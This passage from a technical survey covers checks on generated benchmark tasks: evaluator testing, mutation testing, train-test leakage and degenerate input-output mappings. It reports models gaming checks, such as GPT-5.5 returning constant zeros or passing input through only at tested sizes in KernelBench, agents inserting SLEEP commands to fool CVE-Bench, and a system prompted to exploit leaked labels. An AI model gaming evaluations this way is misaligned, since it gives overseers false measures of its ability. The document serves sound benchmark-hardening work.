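Three runs have a 75% chance of revealing the problem in a test that fails half the time. For a test that fails one time in twenty, the chance is only 14%, and reaching 95% takes 59 runs. Three runs therefore catch badly unstable tests reasonably well but miss most slightly unstable ones. Even slight instability matters, because a single required test that fails one time in twenty would fail 5% of correct submissions.

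### Testing the evaluator on known outcomes

To catch an evaluator that checks too little, developers need wrong submissions that look more plausible than an empty one. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate a computer, expresses the requirement as a formula. Let e be the evaluator, s₀ the initial state, s⁺ a successful final state, and s₁⁻, s₂⁻ and so on a series of flawed final states. A task passes only if

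e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, and e(sₖ⁻) < 1 for every k.

When an evaluator fails, a model rewrites it, and the pipeline tests the new version on freshly generated states. This prevents the model from simply adding exceptions for the states it has already seen. The pipeline discards the task after two unsuccessful repairs.

In Cowork-Gym, Zou and colleagues test each evaluator on a correct completion, the untouched workspace and several kinds of failure, including missing or malformed files, wrong key values and files that contradict each other. In their instructions, they call an evaluator that passes the untouched workspace "a serious defect".

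The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate desktop and web software, gives a good example of how to choose test outcomes. In one task, the agent must approve certain records and export a summary. The developers prepare a complete result, which should pass, and a result with the right approvals but no export, which should fail. Other prepared results contain incomplete updates, changes to protected records, or permitted alternatives. The developers derive the expected verdicts from the request and the starting data, so they do not rely on the evaluator for them. They test the evaluator separately from an agent's attempt at the task, because an agent can complete a task whose evaluator is wrong.

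A flawed outcome is most informative when it has only one flaw. If a result lacks both the approvals and the export, an evaluator that ignores the export will still reject it because the approvals are missing. *AGIBenchmark* therefore requires each of its 147 flawed solutions to fail only the condition it targets.

Valid alternative solutions deserve as much attention as flawed ones when an evaluator is tested. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write evaluators for 222 tasks from existing agent benchmarks, then ran the evaluators on 4,993 hidden test cases, including correct solutions in unusual forms and deliberate attempts to cheat. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote evaluators that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. All 19 models wrote evaluators that were better at rejecting invalid solutions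 than at accepting valid ones.

In one task, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer was closing an account. The generated evaluator's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query, so the evaluator rejected all nine valid solutions for using that query.

Most of these errors should be easy to catch. In the detailed records for nine models, between 88% and 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from evaluators that rejected everything. Running one correct solution would expose every such evaluator. The models in this experiment did not receive a reference solution, but a task generator normally has one. The remaining errors are harder to catch, because an evaluator can accept the reference solution and still reject other valid answers. A repair might also turn an evaluator that accepts nothing into one that accepts only the reference.

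### Mutation testing

Writing flawed solutions by hand takes time, and the person writing them will think of only some of the possible faults. Mutation testing generates flawed solutions automatically. A program makes one small change to a correct solution, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. The tests detect the mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests detect.

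A more familiar measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. But a test can execute a line without checking its result. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a review of ways to check software written by agents, cites research that found only a weak correlation between coverage and a test suite's ability to find faults, after controlling for the suite's size. Test suites that detect more mutants do tend to detect more real faults.

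Statement coverage and mutation score differ in CodeAssay. Its tests execute 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions. Siddeeq and colleagues generated 4,008 mutants from the 185 solutions in the released benchmark, and the tests detected 3,311 of them, a score of 82.6%. The solver sees about half of the tests, and only the rest determine the grade, so the score for these hidden tests is more relevant. They detected 2,999 mutants, or 74.8%.

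Some undetected mutants are not faults. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one, stopping when the counter reaches 10 has the same effect as stopping when it is no longer below 10, so no test can distinguish the two versions. These equivalent mutants lower the score unfairly. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out that no general procedure can identify them all, although they are usually rare. Siddeeq and colleagues did not remove them, so their scores are lower bounds. If 5% of the mutants were equivalent, excluding them would raise the score for the full set of tests from 82.6% to about 87%.

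A more serious limitation of mutation testing is that it cannot detect evaluators that are too strict. An evaluator that accepts only an exact copy of the reference solution would reject every mutant and get a perfect score. In the CodeAssay audit, 28 of the 138 tasks had tests that required behaviour the description did not state. For 59 tasks, the auditor also constructed incorrect solutions that passed the tests. A mutation score can help find tests that accept incorrect solutions, but not tests that require unstated behaviour.

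After repairing the tasks, the researchers regraded 1,890 stored solutions whose text had not changed. The verdict changed for 170 of them, or 9%. Because 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, the overall pass rate barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so the defective tests had made the models look more alike than they were.

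Researchers can also plant faults in the evaluator instead of the solution. Yin and colleagues removed or weakened individual checks in 1,410 ways across their 222 tasks, for instance by no longer requiring a particular argument. They then confirmed that each change altered the verdict on at least one test case. This shows whether the test cases exercise every check they altered. They did not count a crash as detection, since a crash doesn't show whether the check was working.

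Small artificial faults may also differ from the mistakes that solvers make. A model that misunderstands the task may write a long, coherent program for a different problem, and changing a single symbol in a correct program does not produce that kind of error. *Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build entire software projects, therefore tests its evaluators with empty projects and prohibited shortcuts as well as mutants. Its repeated reviews found that one set of tests accepted a program that violated a stated ban on input and output, and that no test enforced another rule.

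### What a passed check leaves open

Once defect (a) is repaired, the clinic task passes every check described so far. The files are present, the functions run, the hidden answers earn full marks and the scores are repeatable. The task still has 600 patients in both splits, a column filled in after the appointment and a mismatch between ranking and accuracy, because none of these checks tests for them. A program can test for shared patients or search the public files for a verbatim copy of an answer, but only if someone has thought to write that test.

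A check aimed at the right property may still test for a weaker one. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit security flaws in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The evaluator searched the database log for that command, but a logged command had not necessarily been executed. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass by adding the command anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by about 33 percentage points.

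### When the solution and the tests share a mistake

In MLE-Smith, the Designer writes the tests for its own scripts. Suppose it mistakenly counts the clinic's cancelled appointments as missed ones. The training labels, the hidden answers and the tests would all contain the same mistake, so every check would pass. According to *AGIBenchmark*, agreement between an evaluator and its reference solution establishes "internal consistency".

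In one real case from VerifierBench, a generated evaluator for repairs to Django, a web framework, rejected repairs that edited certain files, although the task allowed such edits. The agent that wrote the evaluator had tested it on a repair to a different file, so its tests passed. More tests of the same kind would also have passed, because the agent would have kept choosing repairs that its mistaken rule allowed.

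The best remedy is to compare the output with something the agent did not write. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, recommends this for code that writes and later reads its own data, because the same error can occur in both the writing and the reading. The system's developers could use the Linux kernel as an outside standard. For the clinic task, a short independent program could calculate the share of missed appointments from the raw records. If the result is 10% but the hidden answers contain 16%, there is an error in the preparation.

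Many tasks have no outside standard to check against, and the next best option is to separate building the task from writing its evaluator. In Cowork-Gym, an agent in an isolated sandbox writes the evaluator and cannot change the task builder's files. It derives the expected values from the source data and uses the reference solution only as a cross-check. This should catch calculation errors, but it may not help with an ambiguous instruction, which two agents could easily misread in the same way, particularly if they run on the same model.

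### Bugs in the checking code

Evaluators and the programs around them also contain bugs. Before using tasks from existing benchmarks, Yin and colleagues audited the evaluators that came with them. They excluded 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks.

In 35 of those 37 tasks, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A skipped test is one that the test framework did not run, so a submission could earn credit for requirements that had not been checked. One of the other two tasks gave opposite verdicts on the same submission. The last one opened a web page to check whether a malicious script would trigger an alert, but if the browser failed to start, the evaluator detected no alert and recorded a pass.

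Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, had faults in the same kind of code. The evaluator gave full credit when the report contained no tests, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

In each of these bugs, the evaluator treats a missing result as a success. Ordinary submissions rarely reveal the problem because their tests usually run. Developers can check for it by giving the evaluator an empty report, a skipped test and a browser that will not start, and requiring it to withhold credit each time. This is worth doing before generating tasks in bulk, because many tasks typically share one results parser and an error in it affects them all.

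## Checking for leakage between splits and from hidden answers

A task can run without errors and still give away its answers. "Leakage" and "contamination" can each mean three different problems. Split leakage means that records from the test split, or close relatives of them, are also in the training split. Exposed answers are hidden answers that the solver can see in a file, a file name or the instruction. Prior training means that developers have already trained the solver on the task or the data behind it. A pipeline can check for split leakage and exposed answers using only the task package. The evidence for prior training is in the solver's training data, which task builders rarely have.

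### Leakage in science and in model training

Split leakage was a problem in science long before language models wrote benchmarks. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. A running list from Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers from 30 fields by May 2024.

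Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy has eight types of leakage. Several come from poor separation of training and test data, such as duplicate records. Another is using information that a real prediction could not rely on, such as prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The rest come from a test set that doesn't match the scientific claim, for instance because it includes patients from the training set or data older than the training data. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in published models that predict civil wars, complex machine learning models did not do substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

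It is much harder to establish whether a model has already been trained on a task. One approach, membership inference, uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) applies it to code-generation benchmarks. Its method averages 0.67 precision and 0.65 recall, so about a third of the items it flags were not in the training data, and it misses about a third of those that were. The method is too inaccurate to decide whether an individual task is contaminated.

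Generating a new task doesn't rule out prior training on its answers either. Qiang and colleagues took their datasets from Kaggle, so the answers in the private folder are also in a public download. A model may have seen them in training, and a solver with internet access might look them up. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) lists three conditions for such a lookup: the solver has a way to search, the prompt contains something to search for, and nothing blocks access to the answers. Meeting all three shows only that a solver could have found the answers. Running the solver offline prevents lookups, but the model may still have memorised the answers.

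### Exact duplicates

The simplest check for split leakage is to search for test records that also appear in the training split. A program writes each record in a standard form and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical inputs and almost always different otherwise. It stores the training hashes in an index and looks up each test record's hash. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in hardware code, uses this method. Its program joins the code before the gap, the missing code and the code after it, standardises the line endings, and hashes the result. It then discards any test example whose hash is in the training index.

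The check needs only one pass over the data, which would take less than a second for 10,000 clinic records. The program must ignore the appointment number when comparing records, since otherwise every record would be unique. It should also ignore the answer, so that it catches records with identical inputs and different answers, which are a problem too.

In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) ran a hash check on the UCR archive, the standard collection of datasets for classifying time series such as heart recordings. They found exact duplicates across the splits in 17 of the 128 datasets. They then compared the accuracy of MiniRocket, a common classifier, on the duplicated test series and on the rest. The last column, calculated here from their figures, is the difference between its accuracy on the whole test set and on the series without duplicates.

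| Dataset | Test series also in training | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100.0% | 99.1% | +0.3 points |
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2% | 72.2% | +4.4 points |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100.0% | 70.1% | +3.9 points |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5% | 75.2% | −1.0 point |
| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 100.0% | 47.1% | +0.6 points |

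If a share s of the test set consists of duplicates, their effect on the score is s times the difference between accuracy on the duplicates and accuracy on the rest. PowerCons has by far the most duplicates, but they hardly affect its score because the classifier gets nearly everything right. In ElectricDevices, duplicates lower the score because some identical series have conflicting labels. The number of duplicates alone is therefore a poor measure of how much they change the score, but any duplicates are a reason to check how the split was made.

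Hashing misses every copy that differs even slightly, for example because one file contains 0.3 and the other 0.31. It can also wrongly reject records that aren't copies. If a dataset contains only an age group, a weekday and a clinic, many different patients will have identical records, and removing those records would distort the data.

Solvers can run the same checks to exploit leaks. *Spatial Atlas* (2026), an agent system that competes on machine learning tasks, prompts its model to compare ID columns, hash rows and media files, and check the order of dates before training. It also prompts the model to use the training labels for matching rows if more than half the rows overlap. Nobody has measured how often this finds a leak, but a task's developers should assume that some solvers will look for leaks.

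### Near duplicates

To find copies with small changes, a program needs a measure of similarity. For text, a common choice is to break each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and compare the two sets of sequences. The Jaccard similarity of sets A and B is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one instruction has 40 different sequences, another has 42, and they share 36. The union contains 40 + 42 − 36 = 46 sequences, so the similarity is 36/46, or 0.78. A pipeline would flag the pair at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

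The measure drops quickly when someone rewrites a text. A 44-word instruction contains 40 five-word sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. The two versions then share 35 sequences out of a union of 45, which again gives 0.78. Replacing every fifth word changes all 40, so the similarity is zero even if the replacements are synonyms that preserve the instruction's exact meaning.

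Jaccard similarity also misses a short text inside a long one. If all 40 sequences of a test problem appear in a training document with 400, the similarity is only 0.1. *X-Coder* (2026), which generates programming problems for training, therefore measures containment, the share of a test problem's sequences that appear in a single training prompt. In this example, containment would be 1. With sequences of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), the highest containment between its generated prompts and the test problems was below 0.07. *X-Coder* limits this finding to the prompts, since the model that helped generate the data may itself have been trained on related problems.

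Lowering the threshold catches more rewritten copies but also rejects more sound tasks. Generated tasks often share standard sentences about where to save the output and in what format. If two instructions have 40 sequences each and share 15 from such sentences, their similarity is 15/65, or 0.23, even if the tasks have nothing else in common. Some problems are also similar because they are common exercises. *ReMaRL* (2026) screened a set of programming problems for overlap with test benchmarks and set aside 156, including many uncertain matches and elementary exercises. In one, which it describes as a high-confidence near duplicate, both versions ask for a function that selects words by their number of consonants, and both use the example "Mary had a little lamb". The reference programs differ, so a search that compared only code might have missed it.

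Embeddings can catch some of the rewording that word sequences miss. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The threshold is again hard to set. *AssetForge* (2026), which generates business automation tasks, calibrated its threshold with two comparisons. The highest similarity in the no-overlap baseline was 0.9166, and tasks rewritten with synonyms set the upper end of the range at 0.9374. The threshold is the midpoint, 0.9270. A round figure such as 0.9 could have rejected sound tasks because business tasks resemble each other. Since the calibration used synonyms, it provides less assurance about copies with a new structure or a different story.

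No threshold perfectly separates copies from coincidences, so some developers set a low one and have people review the matches. In *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark on quantitative finance, experts remove or rewrite a flagged question only if they confirm the overlap. Their review avoids most false rejections, but their time soon becomes the main expense.

Comparing every test record with every training record also takes computing time. With 8,000 training records and 2,000 test records, it takes 16 million comparisons, and ten times as much data takes a hundred times as many. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, avoids this with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar items the same hash, so the program only compares items that are likely to match. Such shortcuts miss some similar pairs. *Refnd* (2026), a tool for splitting related data, is meant to keep test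 peptides (short chains of amino acids) at most 50% identical to any training peptide. A random split left many test peptides nearly 100% identical to a training peptide. *Refnd* removed most violations of the 50% limit, but its approximate search still left a few.

Images need a different fingerprint. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), on sorting discarded data-centre hardware, gives each image a 64-bit perceptual hash, which changes little when the image changes little. The program picks an image as a centre and groups it with every ungrouped image whose hash differs from the centre's in at most 6 bits. Each group then goes entirely into one split, so no test image has a group mate in the training data. With a random split, 75% of test images would have one.

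That zero shows only that the program kept the groups together; similar images may still cross the split. Suppose image X differs from the centre in 6 bits, and image Y differs from the centre in 7 bits but from X in only 1. The program puts X in the group and leaves Y out, so these two almost identical images can end up in different splits. An independent measure, such as image embeddings, would be a better test. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) uses embeddings to find identical and nearly identical images, and reports that models memorise both kinds.

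### The 600 patients in both splits

In defect (b) of the clinic task, 600 patients appear in both the training and test splits. A solver can learn which of them often miss appointments and use this on the test split. Its score then overstates how well it would do with new patients. The patients' records are neither exact nor near duplicates, since each appointment has its own date, doctor and reason.

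One line of Python finds the defect:

```python
assert set(train["patient_id"]).isdisjoint(test["patient_id"])
```

This check takes a fraction of a second, but it runs only if someone has identified the patient column as the one that matters. A program can't apply the test to every column, because the two splits should share weekdays, clinics and doctors. Choosing columns by name doesn't work either. A rule that tests every column ending in `_id` would pass `appointment_id`, which is always unique, and reject the task because of `doctor_id`.

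An ordinary random split makes this defect very likely. If 20% of appointments go into the test split at random, a patient with k appointments ends up in both splits with probability

1 − 0.8ᵏ − 0.2ᵏ.

This is 32% for two appointments and 67% for five. About 1,900 patients with two appointments each would be enough to produce 600 overlaps.

In their prompts for MLE-Smith, Qiang and colleagues instruct the Designer to split the data "appropriately" but don't mention patients, other groups or dates. The Designer may include the patient test in the checks it writes, but it doesn't have to. They also ask for a repeatable split, but this doesn't prevent leakage, since the same 600 patients will appear in both splits every time.

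A pipeline could instead require each package to name the unit that must stay on one side of the split, in a field such as `split_by: patient_id`. A language model would fill in this field, because the choice depends on what the data mean. A fixed program would then check all 10,000 records. The pipeline could reject any package that leaves the field empty unless the generator explains why the records have no relevant groups.

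The right unit depends on what the task is supposed to measure. If the clinic wants to predict missed appointments among its existing patients, sharing patients between the splits is realistic. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same exception when a scientific claim is about data with the same dependencies. In one UCR archive dataset, the task is to recognise hand grasps from muscle signals, so Swelam and colleagues object that all five people appear in both splits. In a related dataset, the task is to recognise the person, so the same people have to appear in both splits. They object instead that the training and test recordings come from the same session.

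The researchers found such problems in 24 datasets beyond the 17 with exact duplicates. Another 65 lacked the information needed to check, and the researchers could confirm a proper separation for only seven. The hash check needed only the data files. To investigate the groups, language-model agents read the original publications and documentation, and the researchers settled disputed cases. A generator that receives only a table and a short description will often have less information for this check.

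Choosing a plausible unit can still leave some overlap. *bioLeak* (2026), a tool for finding leakage in biomedical data, held out whole studies in one case and still found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples, probably including samples from the same patients in different studies. Deleting the patient number doesn't remove the overlap, since age, postcode and medical history may still identify someone. It also makes the overlap harder to check, so the program should test the raw data before removing that column.

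If the raw data contain no patient number, developers have to rely on indirect evidence that records are related. *PhreshPhish* could not tell which phishing sites came from the same toolkit, so it dropped test sites that closely resembled training sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends suspecting leakage when a model scores much higher with records split individually than with each subject's records kept together. That comparison requires knowing which subjects at least some records belong to.

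Whole tasks can also be variants of one another, which matters when developers train an agent on some generated tasks and test it on others. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which trains a small model on tasks the model itself proposes, reserves entire families of coding tasks for testing before generating any tasks. This keeps variants of test tasks out of training, provided that close variants are grouped in the same family.

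### Order in time

If a task is to predict the future, every training record should be older than every test record. The check is again short:

```python
assert train["date"].max() < test["date"].min()
```

A random split would fail this check, because the solver could learn from appointments in June to predict appointments in March. If a flu outbreak or a bus strike caused many missed appointments in one week, some of them would be in the training data, and the solver could use them to predict the others. As with patients, the check only makes sense if the task is about predicting the future. A task to identify birds from photographs may not need time order.

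Comparing dates doesn't detect leakage through other columns. For example, a column with each patient's total number of missed appointments may include appointments after the split date and so reveal the label. Such columns need a different check. The comparison can also use the wrong date, such as the date staff entered the appointment in the system.

In the clinic task, a strict split by date would leave many returning patients in both splits. To test predictions for new patients in the future, the developers would also have to remove returning patients from one of the splits. Removing them from the test split leaves only first-time patients there, who may behave differently from returning patients.

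When the solver can query a live system, leakage checks need to cover its queries as well as the files. In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks around two simulations, one of a data centre's cooling system and one of a power grid. Some tasks ask what a temperature will be several minutes later, and the recorded data contain the answer. The server therefore caps every request at the task's current time, even if the agent asks for a later one. The researchers also left out a tool for running the grid simulation forward, partly because it could have replayed recorded future values.

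### Answers in files and file names

The solver may see more than the files in the public folder. For command-line tasks, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that an agent can generally read anything that the container's build script creates or copies. A leakage check should therefore examine the finished container as well as the task folder. In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), some of the evaluator's reference information, such as the location of a tumour in a medical scan, comes from data in the setup scripts. The solver cannot see this information in their system, but a pipeline that left such scripts in the container would expose the answers.

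Many exposures involve the evaluator rather than an answer file. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audits 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark and finds a shortcut to a better score in 24. An exposed source of answers was the main problem in only four of those. A common fault was leaving files used for scoring in the agent's workspace. A program can find unchanged copies of such files, but not edited ones, by hashing every file in the private part of the package and looking for the same hashes in the container.

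File names can also leak answers. In a task with chest scans, a name such as `pneumonia_017.png` gives away the diagnosis. MLE-Smith's rule about renaming such files is only an instruction to a model, so a pipeline still needs to check whether the model followed it. A program can search the test file names for category names, but this search won't detect a leak if the new names follow the old order, with all the pneumonia scans numbered from 1 to 500 and the healthy ones after that.

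### Searching for answers word for word

A program can take each hidden answer, standardise details such as capital letters and spaces, and search for it in all the text the solver can see. This takes little compute because the program only has to read that text. Tan and colleagues run such a search in SKT's rule-based gate, and also look for copies of the rules that the solver is supposed to learn from the skill files. If the instruction repeats such a rule, the solver no longer needs the skill.

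Lin and colleagues use a similar search across splits. They reserve half of their 240 tasks for testing and run agents on the other half to learn how much information and which tools each type of task requires. Some of the methods they compare reuse records of these runs, so a test answer in the records could help an agent during the test. Their program verifies that no test answer appears verbatim in the records.

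This search can miss numbers that differ slightly from the correct answer but would still be accepted. One task asks for a water temperature and accepts any answer within 0.6 kelvin. If the correct value is 295.4 and a record contains 295.3, an agent could copy it and get full marks, but the search would find no match. A program could search for any number within the tolerance, but it might flag many unrelated temperatures.

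Rejecting every task whose text contains its answer produces false positives when the answer is short. The word "no" or the number 3 appears in almost any text, so this rule would reject nearly every task with such an answer. Exempting short answers from the check avoids this but misses real leaks. For example, an instruction might illustrate the format by asking for a number "such as 42" when 42 is the correct answer.

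*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, shows how much review work a deliberately sensitive search for leaks can create. Its program searches everything an agent can see for signs of private files, references to the evaluation and leaked context. It produced 348 matches over seven tasks, and human readers concluded that none was a real leak. For instance, the program flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they invented themselves. Automatically rejecting every task with a match would have discarded sound tasks for no benefit.

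Requiring a longer match reduces such coincidences. *The Frontier Must Grow* discards an attempt if the agent tries to open a hidden file or if its output repeats 12 consecutive tokens of hidden content. The token match can't catch an answer shorter than 12 tokens, and standard code or a licence notice could still trigger it.

### Answers in other words

A string search compares characters, so it misses an answer that is worded differently. If the hidden answer is 0.25, the instruction might mention "a quarter of patients" or "one in four". A table might list 50 missed appointments out of 200, which is enough to calculate the answer. Developers can add common variants to the search, but they can't list every paraphrase or calculation. A calculation may also be what the task is meant to test, in which case rejecting the task would be wrong.

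This is why Tan and colleagues follow their search with a language-model review, which also covers hints about the scoring logic. The reviewer can recognise "one in four" as 0.25 and consider whether the solver is supposed to work it out. But its verdict is less predictable than the result of a string search, and a large dataset may contain far more text than the model can read carefully.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a model judge rate exposed answers on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means the agent can reach material it should not have, but it is unclear whether this helps. A score of 3 requires evidence that the agent obtained the answer and passed because of it. The scale separates harmless exposures from ones that changed a result, but if the agent never opens the file with the answers, the transcript will contain no trace of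 the leak.

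## Detecting degenerate and trivial input-output mappings

Even a task with well-hidden answers is worthless as a test if its mapping is degenerate (the output does not depend on the input) or trivial (a shortcut produces the output).

ReLU, a common function in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. If a task's test inputs are all negative, the correct answer is always zero and the mapping is degenerate. If they are all positive, a program can pass by returning its input unchanged, so the mapping is trivial. The inputs need to include both negative and positive numbers to test whether a program computes ReLU.

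The evaluator's tolerance matters too. Suppose f(x) is the correct output for input x, and the evaluator accepts errors of up to τ. A solver that always answers c gets full marks if

|f(x) − c| ≤ τ

for every test input. The mapping is then degenerate in practice, even if f(x) varies slightly.

In a prediction task, the answers can vary a lot and still have no connection with the inputs, as in the earlier example of a shuffled answer column. Such a mapping is degenerate if knowing the input x does not change the probability of any answer y:

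P(y | x) = P(y).

### Why such tasks run perfectly

A task whose correct answer is always zero can still pass basic checks: its files are present, its container starts, the reference solution earns full marks, and the score is the same on every run. An empty submission fails because it contains no output. Developers testing the evaluator on flawed solutions might submit all zeros, but the evaluator would be right to accept that submission.

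Mutation testing can give a warning sign of a degenerate mapping. If the final output is zero whatever the early steps do, changes to those steps produce equivalent mutants, which no test can detect. Many undetected mutants are a reason to examine the mapping as well as the tests.

### Constant answers in KernelBench

Several research groups have studied this problem in KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks on writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). Each task includes a reference program in PyTorch, a machine learning library. The solver writes a replacement that must produce the same outputs in less time. Its score is the speedup, the reference program's running time divided by the replacement's. The tasks cover 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2), and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3).

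METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, audited these tasks in February 2025. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* gives mean(softmax(x)) as an example of a calculation that reduces to a constant. Softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The n shares sum to 1 because their numerators add up to the shared denominator, so their mean is 1/n. For a thousand numbers the answer is always 0.001, so a program can return it without reading the input.

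In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three Level 2 tasks whose output is always zero. Problem 83 begins with a convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring values) and a normalisation. It then takes the smaller of each value and 0, so no value is above zero, and limits the results to the range from 0 to 1, so every value becomes zero. The last step, dropout, sets some values to zero at random and rescales the rest, which leaves the zeros unchanged, so the convolution has no effect on the output.

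For all three tasks, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote code that returned the constant output, zeros, directly. This code ran 71, 34 and 235 times faster than the reference programs on problems 23, 80 and 83. The reference programs took between 0.4 and 4.3 milliseconds, and the replacements took about 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds. Further test inputs could not expose the shortcut, because zero is the correct answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded the three tasks.

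Even three tasks out of 100 can noticeably change the average. With the three tasks excluded, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup on Level 2 was 0.85. Its programs were faster than the reference on about two thirds of the remaining tasks, but the slower ones differed from the reference by larger factors. I estimate from the published figures that adding the three tasks back would raise the mean to about 0.98.

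Problem 23 is less clear-cut than problem 83. It ends by averaging normalised values, and the result is zero because the normalisation subtracts each group's mean. But a PyTorch normalisation layer also scales and shifts its output using adjustable weights, which start at 1 and 0, and with other weights the average would generally not be zero. Varying the weights, as METR did to save some of its flagged tasks, might therefore repair problem 23 but could not repair problem 83.

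### Shortcuts that work only on the test inputs

The function in KernelBench's ReLU task is sound, but the test inputs are unsuitable because they all lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves such values unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns the input as is when its dimensions exactly match those used in the test, and computes ReLU properly otherwise. Testing the program on inputs of other sizes would therefore not have exposed the shortcut. It achieved a 374-fold speedup, the highest that Zhang and colleagues observed.

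Testing a program on different input values can expose shortcuts that pass on the original inputs. Zhang and colleagues run each program on the original inputs and three altered versions: multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with signs reversed. The ReLU shortcut fails on the sign-reversed inputs. In 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models wrote a program that passed on the original inputs but failed on an altered version, although some of these failures came from rounding errors rather than shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues had earlier estimated that KernelBench's narrow test inputs inflated the measured rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

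A loose tolerance can make a sound function degenerate in a similar way. The original KernelBench accepted absolute errors of up to 0.01. A softmax of 10,000 numbers has outputs that average 0.0001, so a program that returns zeros will pass unless a few inputs are much larger than the rest. Softmax is one of the most common operations in machine learning, so it makes more sense to tighten the test than to remove the task. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) does this by requiring a relative error below 1% in 99% of the output values. Of 229 published programs from an earlier project, 53 failed its stricter tests. A relative tolerance fixes the softmax task but not mean(softmax(x)), which always equals 1/n for n inputs, so a program that returns that constant still passes.

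Averages over large inputs cause another version of the problem. Suppose a task computes the mean squared difference between two lists of a million random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a program that always returns 2 would nearly always be within 0.01. METR repaired some tasks of this type by randomising the variance of the inputs. If the test multiplies both lists by a random factor s, the answer is about 2s², so a fixed answer no longer works.

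### What numerical filters catch and miss

METR used three numerical filters to find tasks with degenerate or trivial input-output mappings. The filters flag outputs that are all close to zero, outputs that barely change when the inputs are generated from a different random seed, and outputs that are nearly uniform along one dimension. METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, although the benchmark's developers put the number at 43. METR expected some flawed tasks to remain.

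Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, adapted these filters to screen KernelBench's Level 1 and Level 2 tasks, setting the threshold for variation across seeds at 0.01 and adding a filter that changes only the inputs. They also built a separate benchmark with new tasks, robust-kbench. Zhang and colleagues later built a stricter detector, which flags a task only if its output stays constant under all four versions of the inputs.

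| Filter | Flags a task if | Example it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | All outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01 | The softmax of a single number, which is always 1 |
| Variation across seeds | Outputs vary by less than 0.01 between seeds | A long calculation with a much shorter equivalent |
| Uniformity | Outputs hardly vary along one dimension | A fixed list of very different numbers |
| Constant-output detector | Outputs are the same for three seeds under each of the four input versions | ReLU(x − 2) with inputs between 0 and 1 |

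The last example comes from METR. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is negative and the output is always zero. Multiplying the inputs by 3 takes some of them above 2, so the output varies and the detector passes the task. The original test would still accept a program that always returns zeros. The detector is designed to find calculations that give the same output for every input, so it needs to run alongside tests on varied inputs.

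Requiring a constant output under all four versions avoids many false rejections. When Zhang and colleagues checked only the standard inputs, the detector also flagged a number of Level 3 networks, because the outputs of these untrained networks were so small that rounding errors dominated them. With all four versions, it flagged only problems 23, 80 and 83. The procedure takes 3,000 runs of the reference programs, most of which last milliseconds.

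Wiedemann and colleagues consider the uniformity filter too strict. They saw no problems in the programs written for the tasks it flagged, and an output with only two values along one dimension can naturally vary little. Without that filter and the language-model check described below, 223 of the 250 tasks would remain.

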